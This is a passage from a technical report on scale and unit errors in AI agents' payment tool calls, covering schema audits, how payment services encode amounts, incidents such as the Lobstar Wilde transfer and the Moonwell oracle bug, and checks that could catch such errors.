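| $43 | cents | 4300 | $0.43 | $43 | $0.43 |
| 4300 cents | dollars | 43 | $4,300 | $4,300 | $43 |
| 4300 cents | cents | 4300 | $43 | $43 | $0.43 |

Each habit fails in two of the four rows, and no two habits fail in the same two. An agent that merely copies the number would get full marks on a benchmark that contained only the first and last rows, where the units agree. The test could also show whether models favor dollars or cents, which the tianpan.co essay leaves open.

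The order has to be large enough for the payment service to accept an inflated refund, and the refund should be in whole dollars so that an integer field accepts an unconverted figure. No other figure in the customer's record should be 100 times the refund or a hundredth of it. Otherwise, a refund that is off by a factor of 100 might mean the agent picked the wrong item, as with the $42 lamp in the $4,200 order.

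For scoring, a simulated payment service records the amount that moved, and a program divides it by $43. A ratio of 1 is correct, 100 or 1/100 is a scale error, and anything else belongs in a separate group. The report should give overpayments and underpayments separately because their consequences differ so much. Calls that the service rejects also need their own count, since another shop's service might have accepted them.

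Rupawalla's quality checks suggest a way to test the scorer. Rupawalla planted 141 mistakes in correct runs, including payments wrong by one cent, and checked whether the grading programs flagged them. Here, a tester would try both multiplying and dividing the correct argument by 100 in a sample of runs and confirm that the scorer flags every error. The section on checks and training covers how well judge models spot wrong arguments.

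The schema should vary as well. Lu and colleagues did something similar by removing argument descriptions and making argument names less informative. One version of the refund tool could call its field `amount_cents`, another could put the unit in the description, and a third could leave it out. In the third version, the agent can't know the unit, so it should ask or look it up. A refund made without doing either should count as a failure, even if the amount is correct. Rupawalla applied this rule in a task where a customer had to decide how much money to keep for payroll. An agent that paid the correct $6,000 before the customer had named a figure still failed.

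The same design extends to yen and Kuwaiti dinars, to crypto tokens with 6, 9 and 18 decimals, and to timeouts in seconds and milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues' payment tasks cost between $0.07 and $1.97 each to run, depending on the model. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost about $200 to $5,900 per model, and testing a single refund should cost less, since the payment tasks can involve a dozen purchases. Writing several thousand realistic schemas that differ from one another would be harder than paying for the runs.

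A developer would still have to adjust the result for how often their own tool calls need a conversion. If a model gets 0.5% of conversions wrong and never errs when the units agree, a shop where one call in five needs a conversion would average one error in 1,000 calls. A shop whose tools all use the same unit would see none.

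## Audits of published tool interfaces

A realistic test of unit errors needs schemas like the ones agents use, and published schemas vary widely in how much information they contain. Two research teams have automatically examined thousands of published interfaces, but neither looked for currency or time units, so their results apply to scale errors only by inference. The documentation of individual payment services shows more directly what a model can learn about an amount field.

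### Limits in 2,501 API documents

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, audited 2,501 public documents in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. The documents define 721,320 parameters. A program checked which of them have a limit that software can enforce:

| What the document gives for a parameter | Share of parameters |
|---|---|
| List of allowed values | 7.5% |
| Text pattern or format | 6.6% |
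| Numeric bounds | 1.1% |
| Any of these three | 15.2% |
| A description in prose | 70.6% |

The 1.1% understates how often numbers have bounds, because many parameters hold names, dates or other text. Li and colleagues don't give a separate figure for numeric parameters. But a parameter can count as limited and still accept an amount in either unit. For example, *Create a refund*, from the payment company Clover, requires a refund in cents to be at least 1, and both 42 and 4200 meet that requirement. A format such as `double`, which only describes how a program stores a number, also counts as a limit.

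The other 29.4% of parameters have no description. Li and colleagues write that these parameters also have no enforceable limit, but they counted missing descriptions across all parameters, including those with limits. The share with neither a description nor a limit could be from 14.2% to 29.4%.

The program also looked for rules that appear in a description but not in the schema, and found at least one in 40.1% of the documents. But documents have 288 parameters on average, and at most about 2.4% of all parameters had such a gap. The rate was about four times as high among 1,966 parameters on Monid, a service that gives developers access to many companies' data tools through one account. Li and colleagues suggest this is because software that generates a document from code copies the allowed values into the schema, while people who write descriptions for agents tend to put them in a sentence.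 If so, tools written for agents may have more of these gaps than ordinary web services.

### Malformed calls

Li and colleagues sent malformed calls through Monid to live services from 27 vendors. For each parameter, they compared a call without it, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value, such as `vice_president` instead of `vp`. If the altered value gave the same results as no value at all, the service had ignored it.

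One search tool required callers to write a range of 51 to 200 employees as `51,200`. With that format, a search for vice presidents at companies of this size found 28,417 people. With `51-200`, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, and reported success. A model would have good reason to avoid the correct form because it looks like the number fifty-one thousand two hundred.

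Some services understood the altered value anyway. Of the other calls, all 111 that broke an enforceable limit drew an error. Where the rule stood only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently, which means that the service reported success but returned nothing or the wrong rows. (A breakdown by vendor in the paper's appendix adds up to 122 of 122 and 64 of 82, perhaps because it includes calls that the main count leaves out.)

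The 111 errors mostly show that Monid's validator works. It checks each call against the schema before passing it on, and it raised 110 of the errors. Those calls never reached the vendors, so an agent that contacts a vendor directly might see silent failures in those cases too. All four researchers list Monid as an affiliation, which they disclose as a competing interest.

None of the altered values was an amount in the wrong unit. Such an amount is still a valid number, so it would presumably pass Monid's check, as the calls that broke a prose rule did, unless it fell outside the field's bounds. The rate of 44 in 61 can't be assumed to hold for payments.

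### Putting the allowed values in the schema

Twelve models then received everyday requests, such as finding engineers at US companies, and had to fill in three search parameters. For the department parameter, the description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service didn't accept. After Li and colleagues moved the accepted terms into the schema as a list of allowed values, the models made no errors in 89 attempts.

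This change showed the models the full list for the first time and also made the list enforceable. The other two parameters help to separate these effects, because their descriptions already listed the accepted terms in prose. On those parameters, the models failed in 9 of 178 attempts before the change and 1 of 176 after it. Most of the improvement on the department parameter therefore probably came from showing the models the terms, with a smaller gain from the schema keyword.

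For an amount field, naming the unit in the description or the argument's name would be the equivalent of showing the terms. Enforcement has no equivalent, because no JSON Schema keyword can reject a number for being in the wrong unit. Li and colleagues didn't test either step on amounts.

An audit can find fields that don't name a unit, but it can't show how often a model misreads each one. The rules for all three parameters were only in prose, so the audit would put them in the same category, yet the models' error rates were 2%, 8% and 100%. The 100% rate is not typical of ordinary calls, because the researchers picked requests whose obvious wording the service would not accept.

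The models produced no empty results of this kind with two other vendors. One service didn't document its language codes, but every model wrote `en`, `es` or `fr`, which are international standards. Currency codes such as USD are also standard, but payment services use several units for amounts.

Another service described a field as "Vehicle condition: used or new". When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 attempts, although the service also accepted `cpo`. The service returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues' comparison of calls can't detect this mistake, because the call is valid and its results differ from those of an unfiltered search. For the same reason, it would also miss a refund in the wrong unit.

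### Wrong descriptions on MCP servers

A description can also give a parameter the wrong meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied 10,831 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They counted 3,449 cases of "wrong parameter meaning", in which the description of a parameter doesn't match what the code does with it.

If a tool's description gives the wrong unit, reading it carefully doesn't prevent the error. For example, if a refund tool's description specifies dollars but its code passes the number unchanged to a field in cents, a model that follows the description to refund $42 will refund 42 cents.

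A program extracted each tool's description and code from the server's files, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the mismatches between them. An automatic procedure then put each mismatch into an existing category, or created a new one if none was similar enough. The final 18 categories include 1,285 cases of a parameter without a description and 203 of a wrong parameter type. No category is specifically about units, so an unknown and possibly very small share of the 3,449 cases could cause scale errors.

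The count is uncertain. Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o mini's judgments were correct, and that model lost 20 points in *Fragile Thoughts* when a figure appeared in an unexpected unit. They describe the 3,449 sometimes as servers and sometimes as instances, and a server can offer many tools, so it isn't safe to conclude that 32% of servers are affected. The collection dates from March 2025, and developers may have corrected many of the descriptions since.

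Wang and colleagues also ran experiments that measured which tool a model chose, but not whether it then filled in the arguments correctly. Accurate descriptions raised by 8.8 percentage points the chance that a model chose a given tool.

### How payment services write $42

Stripe's web reference states the unit of a refund amount, but version 22.1.1 of its JavaScript library has a comment on every argument for creating a refund except `amount`. An earlier version, which Stripe generated from its OpenAPI document, also lacks a comment on `amount`. A developer who builds an agent tool from these definitions has to add the unit.

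Developers of other Stripe tools describe the unit of the amount in different ways. *MCP Stripe Server*, listed in Glama's directory of MCP servers, has a payment tool with the description "Amount in cents" next to a currency field that accepts any text. A model that takes this literally might send 420000 instead of 4200 for a ¥4,200 payment. The *create_refund* tool, from another server on Glama, has "smallest currency unit (e.g., cents)", which is correct for yen but gives only a dollar-style example. Composio, which offers Stripe tools to agents, gives both cases in one description, with 100 for $1.00 and 100 for ¥100. The models in *SilentProbe* did badly with a single example, which might favor Composio's wording, but that example stood for a list of words, not a unit.

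PayPal uses major units. Its *amount with breakdown* requires a currency code and a value, both as text strings, and a Ballerina code example writes $100 as `"100.00"`. In PayPal's *Agent tools reference*, which covers the tools that models call directly, the refund tool instead takes a number described only as the refund amount, and the currency is optional. A sample invoice request prices consulting at $150 per hour, so a refund amount of 42 presumably means $42, but the reference doesn't specify this.

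Other interfaces that agents use for money follow further conventions:

- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025 for purchases inside chatbots, uses whole numbers in minor units.
- AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, paired a currency code with a number in major units in its first version, also from 2025.
- x402, the protocol for paying per web request, gives prices as raw amounts in a text string.
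- The Google Ads interface, through which software sets advertising budgets, counts money in micros, or millionths of the major unit, and puts the word in field names such as `amount_micros`.

The table also includes two smaller payment services, Afterpay's *Money object* and Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies*:

| Interface | Type | Unit | Where the unit appears | $42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, refund | integer | minor unit | web reference, but not the library's comments | `4200` |
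| Clover, refund | integer | cents | field description | `4200` |
| Tazapay | integer | hundredths of the major unit, in every currency | separate page | `4200` |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | integer | minor unit | specification | `4200` |
| PayPal, order | string | major unit | implied by the decimal format | `"42.00"` |
| Afterpay | string | major unit | implied by the decimal format | `"42.00"` |
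| PayPal, agent refund tool | number | probably major unit | nowhere | probably `42` |
| AP2, first version | number | major unit | implied by the currency field | `42.0` |
| x402, paying in USDC | string | raw amount | specification | `"42000000"` |
| Google Ads | integer | micros | field name | `42000000` |

An amount's data type is a weak clue to its unit. PayPal uses strings for major units and x402 uses them for raw amounts, while Stripe uses integers for cents and Google Ads uses them for micros. If an agent copied a $42 budget from Google Ads into a Stripe charge without converting it, the charge would be $420,000. Stripe's size limit wouldn't stop it, because the limit is eight digits for most currencies and 42000000 has eight.

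Example code can include a unit conversion without a comment explaining it. In Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, an agent books a $300 flight, and the code creates a payment card with a spending limit of `"30000"`, with no note beside the number that the unit is cents. Someone who adapts the code for a $42 purchase and enters 42 creates a card with a 42-cent limit.

Leaving out the amount avoids unit errors in full refunds. The refund tools from Stripe and PayPal make the amount optional, and PayPal's refunds the whole purchase if it is missing. But some models fill in every field they can. When Li and colleagues gave models a tool with twenty parameters, two models always filled in a parameter whose value they couldn't have known, while five others never did. Such a model would supply an amount even for a full refund, and might get the unit wrong.

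### The same currency at different services

Even two services that both use minor units can disagree about a currency. Stripe and Adyen, another large payment company, scale four currencies differently:

| Amount | Number sent to Stripe | Number sent to Adyen |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Chilean pesos | 5000 | 500000 |
| 5,000 Cape Verdean escudos | 500000 | 5000 |
| 5,000 Indonesian rupiah | 500000 | 5000 |
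| 5,000 Ugandan shillings | 500000 | 5000 |

An agent that sent Adyen amounts formatted for Stripe would charge a customer in Chile a hundredth of the price and customers in Cape Verde, Indonesia and Uganda a hundred times the price. Adyen's Terminal API is an exception among its products because it doesn't use minor units.

Stripe's currency page lists the Ugandan shilling among currencies whose amounts need no multiplication, but a table further down gives it two decimals, as it does the Icelandic króna. A model that relied on the list would send 5000 for 5,000 shillings and charge the customer 50.

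PayPal returns an error for any Hungarian forint amount with decimals. Stripe allows two decimals in charges but requires payouts in whole forints, so a payout amount, which is entered in hundredths of a forint, must be a multiple of 100. That rule catches some payouts that an agent has not converted to hundredths. Stripe rejects a payout of 4,210 forints entered as 4210, but a payout of 4,200 forints entered as 4200 goes through as 42 forints.

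Tazapay avoids currency-specific exceptions by always using two decimals, so 42 yen and 42 Kuwaiti dinars both become 4200. An agent that multiplies every amount by 100 is therefore correct with Tazapay but wrong for both currencies with Adyen.

The documentation for Chargebee, a billing service, labels whole-number amounts "in cents" even for yen, which callers have to enter in whole yen. The unit also depends on whether the business has switched on a feature for fractional prices, so two businesses could give their agents the same tool definition and need different numbers for the same price.

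## Reported incidents

An agent that works with several payment services has many chances to send an amount in the wrong unit, but few public reports describe this happening. In the best-known case, on 22 February 2026, an AI agent sent a stranger about a thousand times the intended amount. Observers attributed this to a decimal error, but the agent's operator gives a different cause.

### Lobstar Wilde

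Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, in his own time. He described its mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents, and had an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. Strangers created a crypto token called LOBSTAR in its honour and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

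On 22 February a user asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent instead sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR (Chloe, 2026, *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*), and nothing stopped or reversed the transfer. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, HodlFM at $441,788 and Pash at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because the market had too few buyers.

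The same day, an X user called Branch proposed that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but had got the decimals wrong by three places, a factor of 1,000. He contrasted LOBSTAR, which has 6 decimals, with a 9-decimal token that he identified as USDC. USDC also has 6 decimals, but SOL has 9.

The figure of 52,439 is weaker evidence than it seems. It has the same first five digits as the amount sent, and Branch's post indicates that he calculated it by adjusting that amount for the decimals. The token's price gives a separate estimate. $320 would buy about 67,000 tokens if the whole transfer was worth $250,000, and about 37,000 if it was worth $450,000. Branch's figure lies in that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

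A bigger difficulty with the decimal-place explanation is that the agent sent its entire token balance. A slip of three decimal places multiplies the intended number of tokens by 1,000, and the result would match the balance only by coincidence. If the agent had meant to send 45,000 tokens, it would have sent 45 million and kept more than 7 million. If it had meant to send 60,000, the transfer would have exceeded the balance and failed. A tool that reduces oversized transfers to the available balance would explain the match, but the published accounts don't mention one.

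According to Pash, the agent crashed because a tool call in its conversation contained a name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every further request. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before shortening a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. By Pash's account, it relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not that its wallet already held about 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

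By this account, the agent made no unit error. It read and wrote the number of tokens correctly but was wrong about where they came from. The account is first-hand and explains why the transfer emptied the wallet, but not why the agent failed to notice the implied price. If $300 had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost less than a thousandth of a cent, roughly a thousandth of the market price.

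A misread balance would explain that too. An agent that assumed 9 decimals would have seen 52,439 tokens, a believable result for a $300 purchase, and could then have emptied the wallet by copying the raw balance, as in the earlier example of the 42,000 USDC wallet. This explanation depends less on coincidence than Branch's, but it contradicts Pash, who wrote that the agent saw 52 million. The arguments and results of the balance check and the transfer would settle the matter, but Pash describes them without printing them. His account therefore remains the best supported, and this case is a doubtful example of a scale error.

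Other accounts of the cause are less useful. The agent posted afterwards that it had tried to send "four dollars", although the user had asked for 4 SOL, about 80 times as much. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, attributes the transfer to a misinterpreted request, which fits neither explanation. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. LOBSTAR's total market value reached about $13 million within a day, but nobody has produced evidence that Pash planned the transfer.

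### Moonwell's price feed

The error at Moonwell a week earlier certainly involved units, but it was in program code. Moonwell is a lending service on blockchains, where users deposit one crypto token as collateral and borrow others. To judge whether the collateral covers a loan, its software gets the dollar price of each token from a program called a price feed, or oracle.

On 15 February 2026 Moonwell activated a new configuration with a faulty feed for cbETH, a token that stands for ether deposited to help run the Ethereum network. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. The feed should have multiplied this ratio by the price of ether in dollars, but it used the ratio alone:

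```
Correct:    1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200
Reported:   1.12, read as $1.12
```

The factor, about 2,000, was the dollar price of ether at the time, so searching logs for errors of round powers of ten would not have found it.

As with a deletion threshold in the wrong unit, a price that was too low led to far larger actions. When collateral no longer covers a loan, Moonwell lets anyone repay part of the debt and take collateral in return at the listed price. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that automated traders took about 1,096 cbETH. At the listed price of $1.12 each, they would have repaid only about $1,200 for tokens worth some $2.4 million. Borrowers lost their collateral, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unsecured loans, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

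Rekt's articles are anonymous, but the code changes and the vote they describe are public. Moonwell's risk manager cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing within four minutes. Correcting the feed took five days because it required a vote and a waiting period, so traders could continue to take collateral during that time.

How much an AI model contributed is less certain. The record of the code change names Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, and OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the faulty code to it on that basis. Rekt also concludes that the AI made the error, although its list of Claude's contributions includes a better check for negative prices and the removal of an unused import, but not the price formula. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, noting that even senior developers could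 have made the same mistake.

Moonwell had an earlier price feed problem in November 2025, when a feed valued one wrsETH, a token worth roughly one ether, at about 1.65 million ether (Web3 Is Going Great, *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*). The safest conclusion about February is that a model helped with the change and did not catch the missing multiplication. GitHub's automated reviewer, the human reviewers and the 99.1% of voters who approved the change did not catch it either.

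Unit errors in code and in tool calls differ in when people can catch them and how far they spread. Code usually exists for days before it runs, which leaves time to test it. Moonwell had tests, but none for believable prices, and a single test that rejected a cbETH price below $1,000 would have prevented the loss. An agent writes a tool call moments before it takes effect, so a check has to run automatically on every call. But a faulty line of code applies to every user at once and repeats until someone changes it, while an agent that sends one refund in cents may send the next correctly. When an agent writes a short script and runs it immediately, nobody reviews the script, and one wrong conversion factor in it can affect every payment in a batch.

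### Errors without an AI agent

People and ordinary software make scale errors too, some of them much larger than Lobstar Wilde's transfer:

| Case | Intended | Executed | Factor | How sure the cause is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, April 2024 | $280 | $81 trillion | about 290 billion | Fairly sure that staff entered it wrongly; the exact slip is unclear |
| Paxos, October 2025 | probably 300 million PYUSD | 300 trillion PYUSD | probably 1 million | Unsure; Paxos cited only a technical error |
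| Bithumb, February 2026 | 620,000 won | 620,000 bitcoin | about 98 million | Very sure: an employee entered the wrong currency |

On 6 February 2026, an employee at Bithumb, a South Korean crypto exchange, entered bitcoin instead of won as the unit when paying out prizes from a promotion, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Bithumb error sends 620,000 bitcoin to users* (2026). The digits were correct, but the wrong unit made the payout 98 million times too large. That factor is the price of one bitcoin in won, just as the factor at Moonwell was the price of ether in dollars. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) compares the error to one in 2018 at Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, where an employee entered shares instead of cash for a dividend.

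Crypto Valley Journal's *Bithumb accidentally distributes USD 44 billion worth of Bitcoin to users* reports that none of the bitcoin reached the blockchain. It existed only as entries in Bithumb's own records, so the exchange was able to cancel 618,212 of the 620,000 credits. Customers had already sold the other 1,788 bitcoin, which pushed the price on Bithumb down by about 16%. Bithumb recovered most of the proceeds, but two days later it was still missing the equivalent of 125 bitcoin.

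Bithumb held only 42,619 bitcoin of its own, so a rule against paying out more than it held would have blocked the payment. Upbit, a rival exchange, has had such a rule since 2017. But the rule would not catch a 40,000-won promotion paid as 40,000 bitcoin, because Bithumb held more than that. Comparing the payout's value in won with the promotion's budget would catch both errors.

Bithumb promised to require at least two levels of approval. South Korea's regulator found that three exchanges compared their records with their actual holdings only once a day, and it plans to make all exchanges do so every five minutes (채, 2026, *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*). Even that could be too slow, because the worst of the price fall at Bithumb took only a minute or two. A check before the payment avoids that problem.

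The Citigroup error shows that a second approver can miss even an absurd amount. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that ten months earlier the bank had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake. A third noticed it about 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed it within hours. No money left Citigroup. The staff had used a backup system whose amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that they had to delete. The zeros may have contributed, but they can't fully explain the error, because adding zeros to 280 doesn't produce a number that begins with 81.

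Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's dollar token. On 15 October 2025 it created 300 trillion PYUSD, more than all the dollars in existence, and destroyed them about twenty minutes later. Observers inferred from the surrounding transactions that it had meant to create 300 million. If so, the amount was too large by a factor of a million, which matches the token's 6 decimals. Software that converted the amount to raw units twice would produce this result, but so would a person who typed six extra zeros. Paxos could destroy the excess because it controls the supply of PYUSD, whereas Pash had no such control over LOBSTAR.

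In *Reducing Number Entry Errors*, Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) use the term "out by 10" for human entry errors that make a number ten times too large or small, which they trace to a mistyped zero or decimal point. They found that many devices and programs accept malformed entries and process them in arbitrary ways. They calculated that better handling of such entries could halve the chance of an out-by-10 error. This figure depends on assumptions about how people mistype, so it doesn't give an error rate for any real workplace.

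The improvement may not carry over to agents. A JSON parser already rejects a number with two decimal points, and the errors that matter in tool calls are numbers that are well-formed but wrong, such as 4200 instead of 42. People's typing errors are also mostly accidental, while agents tend to repeat a misreading.

### Why press reports give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires counting correct payments as well as wrong ones, and newspapers don't count the refunds that agents get right. News reports also aren't a representative sample of the wrong ones. Suppose journalists cover only errors that cost at least $100,000. A payment 100 times too large would reach that threshold if the intended amount was about $1,010 or more, while a payment 100 times too small would reach it only if the intended amount was about $101,000 or more. Even if agents made both mistakes equally often,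 nearly all the reported ones would be overpayments.

The reported sums also tend to be paper values. Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold for about a tenth of the $441,788 in the headlines. Bithumb credited customers with bitcoin worth about 61 trillion won, but 12.3 billion won's worth (0.02%) was still missing after two days. The exchange estimated that customers who sold into the falling market lost about $685,000 (Hindustan Times, *A Bitcoin Blunder for the Ages*). By June it had paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

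Where an error happens partly determines whether it becomes public. Anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, so observers were discussing Lobstar Wilde's mistake within hours. Citigroup's error stayed in the bank's internal records, and a company that reverses a wrong refund in its own records has little reason to announce it. Crypto cases are therefore probably over-represented among reported errors, compared with card refunds or invoices.

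Reports differ even on basic facts. Crypto Valley Journal reports that Bithumb sent 2,000 bitcoin each to 672 customers, which would total more than 1.3 million. The Korean papers' figure of 249 recipients, with prizes of different sizes, fits the total of 620,000. Explanations are harder to check than totals. Branch suggested a decimal error on the day of the Lobstar Wilde transfer, before Pash had published his own account, and coverage still includes both explanations. A count of scale errors based on such coverage would probably include Lobstar Wilde, and might miss Moonwell because its factor was 2,000 instead of a power of ten.

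## Tests of checks and of training

In several reported incidents, a simple check would have stopped an agent's unit error, though news reports can't show how often such errors happen. Developers can also design tools whose units are hard to mistake, and model makers can train models to avoid these errors. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on wrong tool-call arguments in general. None of the tests below measures scale errors separately, so at best they show how well a remedy works on a similar problem.

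### Units in names and values

The simplest change is to rename `amount` to `amount_cents`, which shows the unit to the model as it writes the number and to anyone who later reads the log. Anthropic's 2025 guide to writing tools gives the general advice to use unambiguous argument names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. No published trial seems to compare `amount` with `amount_cents` in otherwise identical tools. The nearest result comes from *SilentProbe*, where models stopped sending invalid search terms once the schema listed the valid ones. But a model can copy a term from a list, while with `amount_cents` it still has to convert the amount.

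Such a trial would be easy to design but would need many calls. If models get 2% of calls wrong with `amount` and 1% with `amount_cents`, a tester needs about 2,300 calls with each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calls should also cover many schemas.

The name `amount_cents` could cause new errors in a tool that takes several currencies, because a model may multiply yen by 100 too. The name `amount_minor` is accurate for every currency, but it helps only if the model knows each currency's exponent.

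A developer can also add example calls to a tool's definition. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in its internal tests. This evidence is closely related to units, because examples can show conventions that a schema leaves open, such as a date format. In a refund tool, one example could give `4200` for $42 and another `4200` for ¥4,200. With only the dollar example, the model might learn the wrong rule for yen.

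Putting the amount and its currency in one object gives the validator something to check. This schema accepts amounts in dollars or euros, as text with exactly two decimals:

```json
"amount": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "value": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]+\\.[0-9]{2}$"},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"]}
  },
  "required": ["value", "currency"]
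}
```

A pattern that requires two decimals accepts `"42.00"` and rejects `"4200"`, so a model that writes the amount in cents gets an error message instead of sending $4,200. This is one of the few ways a schema can catch a wrong unit. It doesn't help if the model writes `"4200.00"`, and it can't be used for yen, which has no decimals. The argument for the pattern is sound within these limits, but nobody appears to have measured how often models that write amounts in cents add the two zeros.

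A validator can require times to be ISO 8601 strings such as `2027-01-01T00:00:00Z` and reject bare numbers. Durations are a little riskier because `PT5M` means five minutes, but `P5M`, without the T, means five months, about 44,000 times as long. Both are valid, so a tool that takes durations still needs an upper limit.

### Conversion by code

A more thorough remedy is to let the model write the amount as a person would and have the tool's code convert it:

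```python
from decimal import Decimal

EXPONENT = {"USD": 2, "JPY": 0, "KWD": 3}

def to_minor(value, currency):
    minor = Decimal(value).scaleb(EXPONENT[currency])
    if minor != int(minor):
        raise ValueError("too many decimals for " + currency)
    return int(minor)
```

The function turns 42 dollars into 4200, 42 yen into 42 and 42 dinars into 42000. It rejects 42.50 yen and fails on any currency missing from the table. It uses `Decimal` because floating-point arithmetic makes 0.29 × 100 slightly less than 29, so a program that cuts off the decimals would send 28 cents. The exponents have to come from the payment service's documentation, since Stripe and Adyen scale four currencies differently.

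With this design, the model only has to copy the customer's figure, so it has no conversion to get wrong. No test has compared this design with conversion by the model. If the code contains the wrong exponent for a currency, every payment in that currency will be wrong, but a developer can catch this with one test per currency before the tool goes into use. The model can still make a read-side error. If a catalogue returns the lamp's price as 4200 cents and the model reads it as $4,200, the code will convert $4,200.

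For refunds, a developer can avoid both problems by leaving the amount out of the tool call. A `refund_items` tool could take an order number and a list of returned items, then look up what the customer paid. The model could still choose the wrong item, but it would never write a price. This doesn't cover partial refunds for damaged goods or goodwill payments, where somebody has to decide the amount.

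Some researchers have instead given the conversion to a second model. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, wrapped each of 25,519 tools in a language model that takes a request in plain words and fills in the arguments. Their system completed 84% of 50 real-world tasks, compared with an average of 22% for three commercial models. The agent in such a system can ask for a refund of "$42" without seeing the schema, but the wrapper model could still enter the amount in dollars when the field takes cents. Jin and colleagues don't report on units.

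### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check runs after the model has written the call and before the money moves. The commonest kind is a fixed cap, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund above $1,000. How useful it is depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose an agent misreads the unit in 0.5% of refunds, half of the misread refunds come out above $1,000, and 1% of the correct ones do too. In 10,000 refunds:

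```
Misread:   50,  of which 25 exceed $1,000
Correct: 9,950, of which about 100 exceed $1,000

Share of flagged refunds that are misread = 25 ÷ 125 ≈ 20%
```

The reviewer looks at about 125 refunds and finds 25 mistakes, while another 25 go through. If the agent improves, the reviewer's work barely shrinks, but the mistakes in it become hard to spot:

| Share of refunds misread | Flagged in 10,000 | Flagged refunds that are misread |
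|---|---|---|
| 5% | 345 | 72% |
| 0.5% | about 125 | 20% |
| 0.05% | about 102 | 2.4% |

A reviewer who finds one mistake in 40 flagged refunds may well start approving them by habit.

These percentages are invented, and a real shop would have to measure its own. The cap prevents a larger share of the dollar losses than of the errors. If every misreading multiplies the refund by 100, the 25 that pass were all meant to be $10 or less, and together they cost the shop at most $24,750. If the misreadings instead divide the refund by 100, the cap catches almost none of them.

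Other checks miss other errors. The table compares the cap with a limit set by the original charge and with reading the amount back to the customer for confirmation. The read-back here uses the amount that the code is about to send:

| Refund | Limit: original charge | Cap: $1,000 | Read back to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42 lamp from a $4,200 order, sent as $4,200 | passes | stopped | customer may say yes |
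| $42 lamp bought alone, sent as $4,200 | stopped | stopped | customer may say yes |
| $8 cable from a $900 order, sent as $800 | passes | passes | customer may say yes |
| $42 lamp, sent as $0.42 | passes | passes | customer objects |
| Correct refund of $1,500 | passes | stopped | customer confirms |

Limiting a refund to the original charge never blocks a correct refund, so the check has little downside, and payment services such as Stripe enforce it anyway. It works least well for small returns from large orders, where an inflated refund can still be less than the charge. The cap catches those errors only if the refund exceeds it. Neither check can stop the $800 refund for the cable, which is within both limits.

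A customer owed a $42 refund has every reason to object to 42 cents but little reason to object to $4,200. Reading the amount back to the customer therefore works best for catching refunds that are too small, and a shop that worries about overpaying needs to read it back to an employee. When the customer is the one paying, as in a booking, the customer will catch an overcharge.

The tool's code should write the read-back question from the final payment instruction and include the currency. Suppose the model intends to refund $42 but writes 4200 into a dollar field. If the model also writes the question, it will read "Shall I refund forty-two dollars?", and a yes proves nothing about the argument. A question written by the code would instead show "four thousand two hundred dollars". Even this fails if the code that writes the question and the code that sends the payment share the same wrong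 exponent. No one has published a measurement of how many scale errors people catch this way. Two Citigroup employees missed an $81 trillion credit, so a person's approval is not a safe substitute for a calculation.

The best check compares the agent's amount with a record of what it should be sending, where one exists. A program can add up the prices of the returned items and stop any refund that is 100 times the total or a hundredth of it. That would catch all four errors in the table and let the correct $1,500 refund through. Wallet transfers often have no such record, but a cap on the share of the balance that one transfer can move would have limited Lobstar Wilde's loss, whatever caused it.

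### A second model as a check

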